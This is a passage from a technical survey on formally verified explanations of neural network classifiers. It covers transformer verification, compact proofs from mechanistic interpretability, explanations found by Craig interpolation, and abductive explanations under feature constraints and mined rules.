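The previous leading method always used the same plane. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a weighted average of the two planes, which is also a valid bound, and adjust the weights until the predicted class provably scores highest or time runs out. They tested ten sentiment classifiers, including transformers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. With six layers, they could prove robustness over distances up to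 3.6 times those of the older method. With one layer there was little difference, because errors have fewer layers in which to build up.

In these tests, only one word varied at a time. Such a proof shows that all the other words together guarantee the class within the chosen distance. They therefore form a weak distance-restricted explanation that omits a single word. A short explanation would require letting dozens of words vary together, which would make the bounds much looser. TinyBERT is far larger than the networks of 2021, but the question asked about it is much easier. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as at a very early stage, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still treats formal guarantees for language models as an unmet need. It proposes looking for them in automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines.

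### What counts as the same answer

A large language model takes as input a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses the standard definition of the model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability for each possible next token. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats this until it draws a stop token.

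The input space is finite but enormous. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) puts the number of 20-token sequences from a vocabulary of 32,000 at about $10^{90}$. Almost all of these sequences are gibberish. If an explanation of a model's answer to "Is this contract valid?" had to hold for every replacement of the tokens outside the explanation, some counterexamples would be strings nobody would ever type.

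Before anyone can prove that an answer stays the same, they have to define what that means. The simplest approach is to turn the model back into a classifier by comparing only a few candidate tokens $T$, such as "yes" and "no". If $f_t(p)$ is the score of token $t$ after prompt $p$, a set $X$ of prompt tokens is sufficient when

$$\forall p'.\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} p'_i = p_i\Big) \rightarrow \arg\max_{t \in T} f_t(p') = \arg\max_{t \in T} f_t(p).$$

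This fits the existing theory, but the guarantee covers only the two candidate tokens. The condition would still hold even if the model were far more likely to begin its reply with "Sorry" than with either candidate.

For longer replies, one could require the model to produce exactly the same text when it always picks the most probable token. This is probably too strict, since a harmless change in the prompt can replace one word with a synonym and change the rest of the reply. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* uses a parser to reduce the reply to a verdict, which allows for different wording. But if the model samples its tokens, the verdict may differ between two runs on the same prompt, so a guarantee has to concern the probability of the verdict.

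*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by how much it raises the probability of the model's reply. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) looks for the shortest prompt that preserves the output closely enough. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies the same idea to the worked examples in prompts. It deletes pieces and reruns the model, much as the deletion algorithm does, and finds that this tends to remove ordinary prose but keep identifiers and logical expressions. All of these methods check what happens when text is missing, but none covers every possible replacement for it, so a shortened prompt that still works is not an abductive explanation.

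Sampling can also produce a kind of certificate. *CluCERT* (2025) uses 1,000 altered copies of each input to certify the robustness of ChatGPT-3.5 to word substitutions. Such methods need only the model's answers, so they work on models that no verifier can handle. Their guarantee is generally statistical and applies to the combined answer over many altered copies rather than the reply to one prompt.

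### Networks that report their own evidence

Another way to avoid the search is to train a network to name the features it needs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, give the network a second output with a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each input passes through the network twice, the second time with the unselected features replaced. The network is trained to minimise

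$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises wrong predictions, $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises a different prediction on the second pass, and $L_{\text{card}}$ penalises large explanations. The constants λ and ξ weight the last two terms.

The meaning of an explanation depends on how the second pass replaces the other features. It can use a fixed value, random values, or the most damaging values that an attack finds within a given distance. For text, Bassan and colleagues used either random tokens or the mask token that marks missing words in BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related.

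The table compares the version trained with mask tokens to Anchors and to SIS, which searches for a sufficient subset after training. "Sufficient" is the share of test texts whose prediction stayed the same when mask tokens replaced all words outside the selected subset.

| Method | IMDB: words kept | IMDB: sufficient | IMDB: time | SNLI: words kept | SNLI: sufficient | SNLI: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
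| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 22 s | 10.0% | 40.2% | 95 s |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 15 s | 12.7% | 49.3% | 23 s |
| Self-explaining | 29.0% | 98.1% | about 0.001 s | 39.0% | 95.9% | about 0.001 s |

The self-explaining network's clearest advantage is speed. On IMDB, SIS explanations were almost as reliable and used fewer words, while on SNLI only the self-explaining network gave explanations that usually held. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both tasks. The comparison is not quite even, because the self-explaining network was trained on masked texts for these tasks, while the ordinary networks that the other tools explained had been exposed to mask tokens only in BERT's general pre-training.

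With random replacements, the explanations contained 49.7% of the words on IMDB and 53.7% on SNLI. In a separate experiment on digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the explanation stays at an arbitrary half of the input when the penalty on size is close to zero. Since the text explanations are also about half the input, the text networks may have learned little about which words to leave out.

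The paper proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is hard. For ReLU networks, the problem is NP-complete even when the other features take a single fixed value. When they can take any value within a given distance, it is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class believed to be harder still. The paper proves nothing about the individual explanations, and the percentages in the table are measurements on test data. For mask tokens, however, a user can check an explanation by running the network once more on the masked text, which identifies the 2% of IMDB explanations that fail. No such shortcut exists for checking the stronger claim that the prediction stays the same under every replacement.

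### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights to work out which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this understanding to shorten proofs about a model's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no other layers, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

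The simplest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 50, 30, 41, the largest number is 50, and the model computes its query from the last number, 41. The other two numbers, 12 and 30, also affect its answer. Gross and colleagues prove that the model gets this sequence right if it gets right every related sequence that contains 12 or 30 but not both. The proof then needs to consider only sequences with at most three distinct numbers.

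They shortened the proof further by using what they had learned about the weights. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the number with the most weight. A proof can replace the large matrices with this rule if it assumes the worst case for everything the rule leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
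| At most three distinct numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplified rule, errors handled carefully | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplified rule, errors handled separately | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in one step. Suppose one part of the model contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, with $y$ between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising each part separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because the first minimum uses $y = 0$ and the second uses $y = 10$. The careful version first moves the average effect of $y$ from one part to the other, which removes most of this error.

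The theorem is that a given model answers at least, say, 95.3% of all inputs correctly. It doesn't explain any single answer or prove that the proposed mechanism is the true one. Researchers use the mechanism to find the proof, and a more faithful description of it tends to give a better bound for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations that researchers have found by other means.

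The main obstacle appears even in this tiny model. Each approximation leaves a small error with no recognisable structure, so a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the theorem became trivial. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why such errors don't add up.

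### Circuits with guarantees

Much mechanistic interpretability research looks for *circuits*, small parts of a network responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network to constant values and checking on sample inputs that the output barely changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the samples with a proof. It joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and uses a verifier to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount for every input in a region.

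The search for a small circuit resembles the deletion algorithm, but monotonicity can fail for circuits. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines its components with exclusive or, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. A circuit with the components $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$ computes $x_2$, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both does not, so a single pass of the deletion algorithm would keep all three components. They show that monotonicity holds if the circuit must also work when the rest of the network takes any values from a sufficiently broad range.

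On four image datasets, all the circuits found with the verifier were robust in the chosen regions, compared with between 9.5% and 46.5% of those found by sampling. The circuits found with the verifier were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, while sampling took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues did not test language models.

The largest language model with a proof of this kind is a modified version of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how it chooses a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a quotation. He first trained a variant with functions that are easier for solvers to handle, then removed its normalisation steps, which involve division and square roots.

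Even then, Somani could not find a small circuit that was always right. A 17-connection circuit for quotation marks failed on one of 512 new prompts. For the equivalent task with brackets, the only circuit that passed the last test used all 144 attention heads. He therefore replaced two heads with short programs that choose which earlier token to copy from. He retrained only the weights that read and write these programs' results, and got a three-connection circuit that contained one of the programs.

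For 1,280 prompts, Somani proved that the circuit chooses the correct one of the two marks and that each connection is necessary for half of the prompts. The choice also stays the same if every number in the internal vector from which the model computes its final scores changes by up to 0.01. The verification took 67 seconds. Somani acknowledges that he could have checked the circuit's choices by running it on all the prompts. The proof adds most for the continuous changes, because they can't all be tested individually.

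The result does not extend to other prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. The result also does not show that one of the two marks would be the model's most likely next token, or that the original GPT-2 closes quotations in this way. The circuit Somani verified is enough to do the task, but the full model can usually do it without the two programs. When he switched both off, it still chose the right mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

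## Explanations that state relations between features

An abductive explanation fixes each of its features separately, so it cannot state a condition on two features together. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns class 1 if

$$x_1 + x_2 \geq 1.$$

For the input (0.8, 0.7), the sum is 1.5 and the class is 1. If an explanation fixes only $x_1$, then $x_2$ can fall to 0 and the sum to 0.8, which changes the class. If it fixes only $x_2$, the sum can fall to 0.7, which also changes the class. The only abductive explanation therefore fixes both features and covers only the input (0.8, 0.7). The inequality covers every input in the class, which is half of the square, and shows why those inputs belong to the class.

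Inflated explanations, which give ranges instead of exact values, recover part of this. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm that starts from an abductive explanation and widens one feature at a time. If it widens $x_1$ first, with $x_2$ fixed at 0.7, $x_1$ can range from 0.3 to 1. Then $x_2$ can only range from 0.7 to 1, because $x_1$ may be as low as 0.3. The resulting box covers 21% of the square. Widening $x_2$ first gives a different box that covers 16%. Even the largest possible box, in which both features range from 0.5 to 1, covers only 25% of the square, which is half of the class.

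A group at the University of Lugano therefore drops the boxes. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) define a *space explanation* of class $c$ as any formula $\varphi$ over the features such that

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}.\ \varphi(x) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

An abductive explanation is the special case in which $\varphi$ only fixes certain features to the instance's values. In general, $\varphi$ can contain inequalities that combine many features, such as $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$.

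### Craig interpolation

To find such formulas, the Lugano group uses a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1957. It concerns two statements $A$ and $B$ that contradict each other. There is then always a third statement $I$, called an interpolant, with these properties:

1. $A$ implies $I$.
2. $I$ contradicts $B$.
3. $I$ uses only variables that occur in both $A$ and $B$.

Let $A$ be "it is raining and today is Tuesday" and $B$ be "it is not raining and the shop is open". Then "it is raining" is an interpolant. It leaves out the day and the shop, which have nothing to do with the contradiction. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025), an introductory chapter, presents four ways of computing interpolants for statements of this kind.

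To explain a classification, formula $A$ sets the features to the instance's values. Formula $B$ encodes the model, the allowed inputs, and the condition that the class differs from the one the model gave the instance. $A$ and $B$ contradict each other, so an interpolant exists. The instance satisfies the interpolant because $A$ implies it. The model gives the same class to every allowed input that satisfies the interpolant, because the interpolant contradicts $B$. Since $A$ contains only the input features, the network's internal neurons cannot appear in the interpolant.

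In the example, $A$ contains $x_1 \geq 0.8$ and $x_2 \geq 0.7$, while $B$ says that $x_1 + x_2 < 1$. A solver proves the contradiction by adding the two inequalities in $A$, which gives $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1.5$. Different interpolation algorithms can read different explanations off this one proof:

| Name of the setting | Interpolant | Share of the class covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | $x_1 \geq 0.8$ and $x_2 \geq 0.7$ | 12% |
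| Strong | $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1.5$ | 25% |
| Mid | $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1.25$ | 56% |
| Weak | $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$ | 100% |

"Strong" gives the sum of the inequalities from $A$, and "weak" gives the negation of what the proof used from $B$. A logically weaker formula covers more inputs.

The weak interpolant covers the whole class here only because the model is a single inequality. For a neural network, the solver has to split the problem into cases, based on whether each neuron is active (its sum is positive) or inactive, and it finds a contradiction in every case. The algorithm then joins the inequalities from these cases with "and" and "or". The resulting interpolant depends on which proof the solver finds and may cover only part of the class.

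### One query per explanation

The deletion algorithm needs one solver call per feature, while interpolation needs only one in total. Labbaf and colleagues compared the approaches on a network that has a single hidden layer of 50 neurons and predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical indicators. The table gives averages over 303 patients, with interpolation in its weak setting.

| Explanation | Features not fixed to one value | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
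|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The interpolants never fixed a feature to one value, but they were not more general than the range explanations in every respect. Labbaf and colleagues consistently found that the two overlapped and neither contained the other.

Interpolation also produced about five times as many conditions, each of which can involve several features. For a digit-recognition network with 200 hidden neurons, the weak setting took about 10 seconds and gave 209 conditions over 784 pixels. An even weaker setting gave more than 67,000 conditions.

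A program can shorten an explanation by removing every condition that the proof does not need. On the heart data, this cut the weak interpolants from 51 conditions to about six, but raised the time from 0.04 to 8 seconds because it requires many more solver calls. On the digits and an obesity dataset, it did not finish within the two hours allowed per dataset.

Labbaf and colleagues can also interpolate over two features and keep the rest fixed, which gives a region they can plot in two dimensions. One of their charts links a high risk of heart attack to greater age and lower blood pressure. They say this relation resembles the real world, but doctors usually worry about high blood pressure. The network may have learned something odd, or the relation may hold only for patients who match this one in the other 11 indicators. A cardiologist could spot the relation on the chart, whereas an abductive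 explanation would only have listed the patient's own values.

The interpolation method's running time barely changed as the images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, while that of VeriX, which sends a query for each pixel, rose steeply. But when the researchers added hidden layers, interpolation slowed down more than VeriX did.

### Fixing neurons without losing the proof

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, address this by using each neuron's activation at the instance. They can *guide* a neuron, so that the solver first tries the case that holds at the instance and tries the other only if it has to, which changes only the order of the search. They can also *fix* a neuron, which removes the other case from the problem.

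Fixing neurons replaces the network with a simpler one, so a result proved for the simpler network might not hold for the original. To prevent this, the program adds a condition to the explanation for each fixed neuron, requiring that the neuron be in the same state as at the instance. Any input that meets these conditions gets the same scores from both networks. If it also satisfies the formula found for the simpler network, its class is guaranteed in both. The explanation does not cover inputs that put a fixed neuron in a different state.

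A small network from the paper shows the effect. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = \max(2x_1 + x_3,\ 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(-x_1 + x_2 - x_3,\ 0),$$

and it returns class 1 if $h_1 - 4h_2 \geq 0$. At the instance (1, 1, 3), $h_1$ is 5 and $h_2$ is 0, so the class is 1. Fixing both neurons sets $h_2$ to 0 and adds the conditions $2x_1 + x_3 > 0$ and $x_2 \leq x_1 + x_3$. Class 2 can no longer win in the simplified network, because $h_1$ is never negative. Nothing else needs proving, and the two conditions are already an explanation. The first fails only when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both zero, so the second does nearly all the work.

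The same group's survey, *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2026), uses this network to compare other types of explanation. Calculating how much of the input space each of them covers gives the following:

| Explanation of the class at (1, 1, 3) | Share of the input space |
|---|---|
| Abductive: $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 3$ | 0% (a line) |
| Ranges: $x_1 \geq 1$ and $x_3 \geq 3$ | 19% |
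| Relation: $x_1 + x_3 \geq 4$ | 50% |
| Both neurons fixed: $x_2 \leq x_1 + x_3$ | 83% |
| The whole class: $6x_1 + 5x_3 \geq 4x_2$ | 91% |

Fixing neurons sounds as if it should make an explanation narrower, but here it gives the widest of the four.

In a larger network, fixing every neuron may be too restrictive. To decide which ones to leave open, the program runs an attack that looks for a similar input with a different class, then compares the two inputs. Neurons that are active for one and inactive for the other probably matter for the change of class, so the program leaves them open and fixes the rest. It also leaves a neuron open if its sum is very close to zero, since a tiny change in the input could switch it.

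### Results on deeper networks

Kolárik and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer. The networks that classified images of digits, traffic signs or small colour photographs had up to 14 hidden layers, and those for the medical data, on heart disease and obesity, had up to eight. The researchers explained 100 inputs from each dataset. The time limit per explanation was 5 minutes for the medical data, 10 for the digits and photographs, and 15 for the traffic signs.

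The 2025 method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Guiding alone was a large improvement. Fixing every neuron was fastest on the medical data and the traffic signs, but it had time-outs on deeper networks for digits and photographs, where the linear arithmetic was hard for the solver. The mixed strategy, which leaves the neurons found by the attack open, avoided this problem and usually ranked first or second.

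To check whether the speedup reduced coverage, the researchers compared explanations on heart attack networks with one to four layers. With the strong setting, which stays close to the instance, the explanation with all neurons fixed always covered everything that the explanation with guided neurons covered. They suggest that interpolation generalises better when it has fewer cases to combine. With weaker settings, the explanations often only partly overlapped.

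Fixing every neuron, however, reduces the network to a single linear function, which leaves a solver little to do. One could write down an explanation directly, with one inequality for each hidden neuron and one for each rival class. For 14 layers of 50 neurons, the neurons alone require 700 inequalities, each with up to 3,072 coefficients (one per input of a traffic sign image), or about two million in total. The speed of this strategy is therefore weak evidence of how well interpolation works on deep networks. The mixed strategy is a better test, because the solver still has cases to resolve.

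The Lugano method was much faster than VeriX on the image data, while VeriX was slightly faster on the heart data. With 200 neurons per layer, VeriX failed on most of the image problems but still did well on the medical ones, and more of the Lugano method's configurations also timed out. VeriX dates from 2023, and faster methods have appeared since. Kolárik and colleagues could run its successor, VeriX+, only on the simpler problems, and they left a comparison with abstraction refinement to future work. The tools also compute different things, since VeriX looks for a short list of pixels and the Lugano method does nothing to keep its formula small.

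### Whether "abduction" is the right word

In the 2025 paper, Labbaf and colleagues also argued that the literature on abductive explanations misuses the term "abduction", because these explanations are tied to the values of one sample and abduction in general is not. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call this an "emergent controversy" and reply in an appendix to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

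Their reply relies on a definition that Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob used in 1995. That definition requires the hypotheses to come from a given list of candidates and to be consistent with the background knowledge. For a classifier, the candidates are the instance's feature values, and the sets of these values that entail the class are exactly the weak abductive explanations. The hypotheses are always consistent with the background knowledge because the instance satisfies all of them.

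The Lugano survey defines abduction as finding any formula $\varphi$ over the inputs that does not contradict a background formula $T$ and that, together with $T$, implies an observation $O$. The definition does not require $\varphi$ to come from a list of candidates. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025) describes abduction in similarly broad terms, as the search for a hypothesis that makes a knowledge base entail an observation.

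Abductive explanations meet both definitions, so the charge of misuse is wrong. The Lugano group is right that the broad definition allows many more explanations, and its later paper on neuron activations describes the older methods more fairly, as special cases of abduction. But restricting the candidate hypotheses to single feature values keeps an abductive explanation readable. If any formula is allowed, the most general explanation is the exact rule for the class, which for a neural network can be as complicated as the network itself.

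### What a reader can do with the formula

Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations "remain large and complex". An explanation from VeriX takes up a few kilobytes, while one of theirs can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. They argue that people can still interpret an explanation of this size, because other software can turn the formula into a picture within seconds.

For images of digits, the picture is the darkest image that the explanation covers. It shows how far the pixels can darken together without changing the class. In the published examples, large parts of the digit fade, whereas under VeriX's explanations only a few isolated pixels turn black. This is good evidence that the formula covers more images than VeriX's explanations do. But the picture is only one of the infinitely many images the formula covers, and it shows none of the relations between pixels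 that were the reason for using a formula.

Charts of two features at a time show relations between them. A *slice* fixes all the other features at the instance's values, so it is exact but does not cover their other values. A *projection* marks a pair of values if some choice of the other features puts the input inside the explanation, which makes the explanation look larger than it is. There are 78 pairs to look at with 13 medical indicators, and 306,936 with 784 pixels.

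The formula is more useful to a program than to a human reader. A bank could check which of its past applicants satisfy the explanation of a new decision, and the model would be certain to give all of them the same class. A solver can also test whether one explanation covers every case that another does. Neither use requires anyone to read the formula, which is practical only in cases like the heart data, where shortening left about six conditions.

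### Concepts instead of pixels

Long formulas over pixels would matter less if explanations could use larger units. The simplest is a patch of neighbouring pixels, or *superpixel*. The Lugano survey mentions work by Chockler and colleagues that explains image classifiers in terms of superpixels. Patches fit easily into the formal approach because a patch is a set of features, so the deletion algorithm can free a whole patch at a time and the guarantee still holds for the original pixels. Dividing a digit into 49 patches of 16 pixels would reduce the queries from 784 to 49. The explanation might contain unnecessary pixels, since the algorithm never tests them individually.

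Concepts such as "red" or "octagonal" are harder, because something has to detect them in the image first. The survey describes networks with a layer of human-defined concepts through which all information must pass. It also describes a 2022 method by Ferreira and colleagues that maps a network's activations to concepts and derives logical rules from them. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the two standard types of formal explanation to concepts.

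If a network has a concept layer, a solver can treat the concepts as the features and explain only the part of the network that comes after them. It might prove that "red" and "octagonal" together guarantee the class "stop sign". Such an explanation is short and easy to understand, but the guarantee begins at the concept layer. If a sticker makes the network miss the octagon, the network can fail to recognize the stop sign even though the proof is still valid. To cover that case, a verifier would have to prove that the network detects the concept correctly, which would require a formal definition of "octagonal" in terms of pixels. The solver would also have to consider every combination of concepts, including impossible ones such as a sign that is both round and octagonal.

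## Inputs that cannot occur: what a guarantee should range over

A solver looking for counterexamples may return an input that cannot occur, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The explanation then needs another feature to exclude that input.

Suppose a hospital's program uses two yes/no features, $x_1$ for "pregnant" and $x_2$ for "female", and returns class 1 only if both are 1. The input (1,1) represents a pregnant woman. If the explanation fixes only $x_1$, the solver finds the counterexample (1,0), and if it fixes only $x_2$, the solver finds (0,1). The only abductive explanation is therefore $\{x_1, x_2\}$. But (1,0) represents a pregnant patient who is not female. If all pregnant patients are female, this input cannot occur, and fixing $x_1$ alone is enough to guarantee class 1.

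The constraint also changes the contrastive explanations. Over the whole feature space, changing either feature alone leads to class 0. With the constraint, only changing $x_1$ does, because changing $x_2$ alone produces the impossible patient.

### Writing the constraints down

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. If $C(x)$ means that $x$ satisfies the constraints, a set of features $X$ is sufficient when

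$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big(C(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

Existing tools can compute such explanations if they work on a modified function that returns the class being explained for every impossible input. In the hospital example, this function is 1 at (1,0) as well as at (1,1), so it equals $x_1$. If impossible inputs counted as class 0 instead, (1,0) would remain a counterexample. Gorji and Rubin show that this alternative gives the longest explanations and their own definition the shortest.

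Some constraints are beyond dispute because they come from the way the data are stored. In a dataset on head injuries, each of seven age groups has its own yes/no feature, and exactly one of the seven must be 1. The domain theory in PyXAI consists of constraints like this. In a decision tree that Gorji and Rubin trained on the head-injury data, one patient's path has five conditions. The ordinary abductive explanation has four, two of which are "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". The constraint allows "in age group 1" to replace both, which leaves three conditions.

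The explanation with four conditions remains valid and applies to five age groups instead of one. Gorji and Rubin return both explanations because this one is more general and the other is shorter.

### Correct explanations that miss the point

Constraints can also create explanations that have little to do with how the model works. Gorji and Rubin trained another tree to recognise whether X has won a finished game of noughts and crosses. On one board, X holds the top row and O holds the two bottom corners. The tree's decision for this board has eight explanations without constraints, and 46 with the constraint that X moves first and the players alternate.

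In one of the 46 explanations, X has won because O is in the bottom right corner and the centre, middle right and bottom middle squares are empty. The reasoning is sound, although it mentions none of X's marks. O has at most three marks, and every line through that corner contains an empty square, so O cannot have won. The game cannot be a draw either, because it is finished and has empty squares.

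Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, trace such results to dependencies between features. Suppose a model uses only whether a patient is pregnant, and returns class 1 if the patient is not. For a male patient, "not pregnant" is an explanation, but so is "male", because the constraint rules out pregnant men. Sex therefore counts as a relevant feature although the model doesn't use it, and an audit for discrimination based on these explanations would raise a false alarm.

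The number of explanations can also grow very large. Suppose a model admits everyone who has passed a test, and passing means answering at least 10 of 20 questions correctly. If each answer is also a feature, a candidate who got everything right has one explanation that mentions the pass and 184,756 others that each list ten correct answers.

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to compare explanations by their coverage, the set of possible inputs to which they apply. They discard an explanation if another valid one covers all the same inputs and more. "Not pregnant" covers all the men and most of the women, so they discard "male". Only the pass remains as an explanation of the admission. If several explanations cover exactly the same inputs, they keep one. Of the definitions they compare, only this one satisfies all seven properties they consider desirable.

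Comparing coverage takes more computation. Besides ruling out counterexamples, a solver must show that no rival explanation covers more inputs, and each rival needs its own search for counterexamples. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this test is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, the class whose problems are the complements of those in $\Sigma_2^P$, which was discussed earlier in connection with self-explaining networks.

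Their rule would also discard the short explanation in the head injury example, because the longer one covers more patients. Gorji and Rubin had considered such a requirement and left it out for this reason. The requirement is better suited to an auditor who wants to know what the model uses than to a patient who wants a short answer.

### Mining rules from data

Few datasets come with a list of constraints. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract them from the training data. Their program deletes the class column, then treats each remaining feature in turn as the class. For the marital status "married", for example, a MaxSAT solver searches for short if-then rules that predict it from the other features without exception in the data. One such rule in census data is "if the relationship is 'husband', the status is 'married'".

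Yu and colleagues prepared 62 versions of 24 public datasets. They found an average of almost 2,000 rules per dataset, with at most five features per rule. Finding the rules took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 versions.

The rules enter the solver as extra constraints, so a counterexample must also satisfy every rule. The deletion algorithm works as before, and the abductive explanations are still the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones.

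Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a short list of instructions that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000:

1. If the person is married, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict a low income.
3. Otherwise, predict a high income.

A separated man who does not live in a family gets a low prediction. Without rules, the explanation consists of his marital status, relationship and sex. Two rules hold in a sample of six people, "husbands are married" and "men who do not live in a family are separated". When these rules are added, his relationship and sex are sufficient, because only the status "married" could change the prediction while those two stay fixed, and the second rule excludes it.

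Before the rules were added, changing his status alone was a contrastive explanation. With the rules, he would have to change both his status to married and his relationship to husband.

Yu and colleagues prove that every abductive explanation computed without the rules contains one computed with them, and that every contrastive explanation computed with the rules contains one computed without them. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations, without and with the rules.

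| Dataset | Decision list: abductive | Decision list: contrastive | Boosted trees: abductive | Boosted trees: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (*adult*) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 1.01 → 1.15 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 1.06 → 1.15 |
| Lending Club loans | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.00 → 1.41 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 2.04 |
| Reoffending (*recidivism*) | 9.51 → 5.58 | 1.00 → 1.23 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 1.17 → 1.67 |

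In extreme cases across all the datasets, the smallest abductive explanation shrank from 17 features to 2, and the smallest contrastive one grew from 1 feature to 15. The longer contrastive explanations are an improvement, because it doesn't help to know that a single change would reverse a decision if that change can't happen on its own.

The rules also changed how many of the heuristic explainers' explanations counted as correct. The next table gives the percentages, first when any input could serve as a counterexample and then when only inputs that satisfy the rules could.

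| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

These figures suggest that many of the counterexamples in the 2019 experiments with LIME and Anchors described people who could not exist. On boosted trees, 27% of Anchors' explanations still fail, down from 86%. SHAP scores high partly because its explanations are long. Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose score supported the decision, and most of the correct explanations from all three tools contained unnecessary features.

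### When a mined rule is false

A rule that holds throughout the training data may still have exceptions in the world. For example, the rule that men outside a family are separated is true of the six people in the sample but false in general.

A false rule only sometimes makes the guarantee wrong. A man who has never married and is not in a family breaks the rule, but the model still predicts a low income for him, so the guarantee holds. A married man who lives apart from his wife also breaks the rule, but the model predicts a high income for him, so the guarantee is wrong.

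Yu and colleagues tested their rules on people whose data they had not used to mine them. On average, a rule held for 99.1% of these people. But the solver uses all the rules together, and with 2,000 rules of this accuracy, a new person violates about 18 on average, although the violations may be concentrated in a few unusual people.

If the instance being explained breaks a rule, the explanation may cover no permitted input. This happens when the explanation fixes the values that clash with the rule. The guarantee is then true only because no input is left that could contradict it. Yu and colleagues' theorems assume that the instance satisfies the rules, so a program should check this first.

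Their main safeguard is to report which rules an explanation needed. The program removes the rules one at a time and restores any that the explanation fails without. This leaves a minimal list of assumptions, and the guarantee covers every input that satisfies them, whether or not the other 2,000 rules are true. A person can then read the list and object to any assumption they think is wrong.

People can judge a rule like "husbands are married" from experience, but more than a quarter of the rules used on the *recidivism* data involved more than five features, and few people could judge those the same way. Even the textbook rule that only women become pregnant fails for a pregnant transgender man whom the hospital has registered as male.

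### Letting another model decide what is realistic

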